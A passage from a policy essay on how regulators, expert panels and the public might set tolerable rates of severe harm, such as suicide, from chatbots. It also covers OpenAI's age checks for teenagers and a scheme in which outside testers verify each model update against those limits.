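The survey has other limitations. Many participants belonged to the OECD's own network of AI policy experts, who may favor panels more than other people do. The statements concerned advanced AI in general, and the experts answered them before the events of April 2025, so they may not have had lonely or suicidal users in mind. The survey also did not cover whether thresholds were a good idea. And a panel is a way to discuss a decision, so somebody still has to make it when the members disagree.

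The experts gave moderate support to three ways of justifying a limit on risk: expert opinion (0.63), precedents from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were evenly divided on whether crossing such a limit should automatically block a release (0.00), mainly because estimates of risk are unreliable. They gave much stronger support to checking each new version of a system against its thresholds (1.30), which would make behaviour updates subject to the rules.

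### The public and the risks people accept

Experts supported public input less (0.66) than input from academics (1.43) or even AI companies (1.12). Some participants doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public to estimate c. But deciding whether a more pleasant chatbot is worth one additional suicide per 20 million users takes no technical knowledge, and engineers' answers deserve no more weight than other people's.

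Schuett and colleagues also ran an open consultation with 45 participants, eight of whom mentioned public consultation as a way to set thresholds. The OECD announced the consultation mainly on its website, by email and on LinkedIn, so the responses are a poor guide to what ordinary users want.

Another approach is to infer what people tolerate from the risks they already take, such as those of driving. The American engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about 1,000 times as high from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefits. If that held for chatbots, the limit would depend almost entirely on whether using one counts as voluntary. In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people about 30 activities and technologies and found that they considered many existing risks too high, so people evidently put up with risks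 they don't approve of. Schuett and colleagues' experts were neutral on using people's existing behaviour to set limits (−0.02).

No known study has asked people what rate of severe harm they would accept from a chatbot. A useful study would describe two versions of a chatbot to participants, give the expected number of severe harms from each, and ask which version a company should release. It could then tell half the participants that a member of their own family is at high risk and see whether the answers change.

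Individual consent cannot replace a decision about the limit, because a user can't consent to a one-in-a-million risk that nobody has estimated. Publishing even a rough limit would help, since adults could compare chatbots' limits before choosing one.

### Children

Arguments from consent are hardest to apply to teenagers. OpenAI's terms require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, but according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT does not check for it at sign-up. A parent gets alerts only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, and the teenager can unlink them at any time. So the teenager in effect decides whether the parent has any oversight, and is perhaps least likely to choose it when something is wrong.

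A stricter limit for minors also protects only the users whom the company identifies as minors. The institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young teenagers in more than 160 chats over seven days. They mentioned middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

OpenAI told Axios that its system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some added protection. Seven days was therefore too short to show that the system never works. But even if it works as OpenAI describes, a 13-year-old who gives a false age may spend two weeks with weaker safeguards than OpenAI considers right for that age. A limit on harm to teenagers should include these users. Otherwise, a company could meet the limit more easily by failing to identify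 them as teenagers.

### Splitting the decision

The body that sets a limit need not be the one that has to meet it. A regulator, advised by a panel, could choose the tolerable rate of harm for adults and a lower one for minors. The company would turn each rate into a maximum share of bad responses and test every update against it. An accredited outside tester would then check the results using conversations the company had never seen. Schuett and colleagues' experts favoured outside testing of this kind (1.28). People who were harmed anyway could still go to court.

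This arrangement addresses the objection that regulators are too slow, because the regulator would set a rate every few years instead of approving each update. It also works for both small companion apps and ChatGPT, provided the regulator chooses which products to cover based on how people use them rather than how capable their models are.

Its weak point is c, the chance that a bad response causes severe harm. As in the first section's example, two companies under the same limit on harm could choose different values of c and so defend maximum rates of bad responses that differ by a factor of 100. Whoever chooses c may therefore have more influence over the result than whoever chooses the limit. The regulator would have to set or at least approve c too, even though it currently knows no more about the true value than the companies do.
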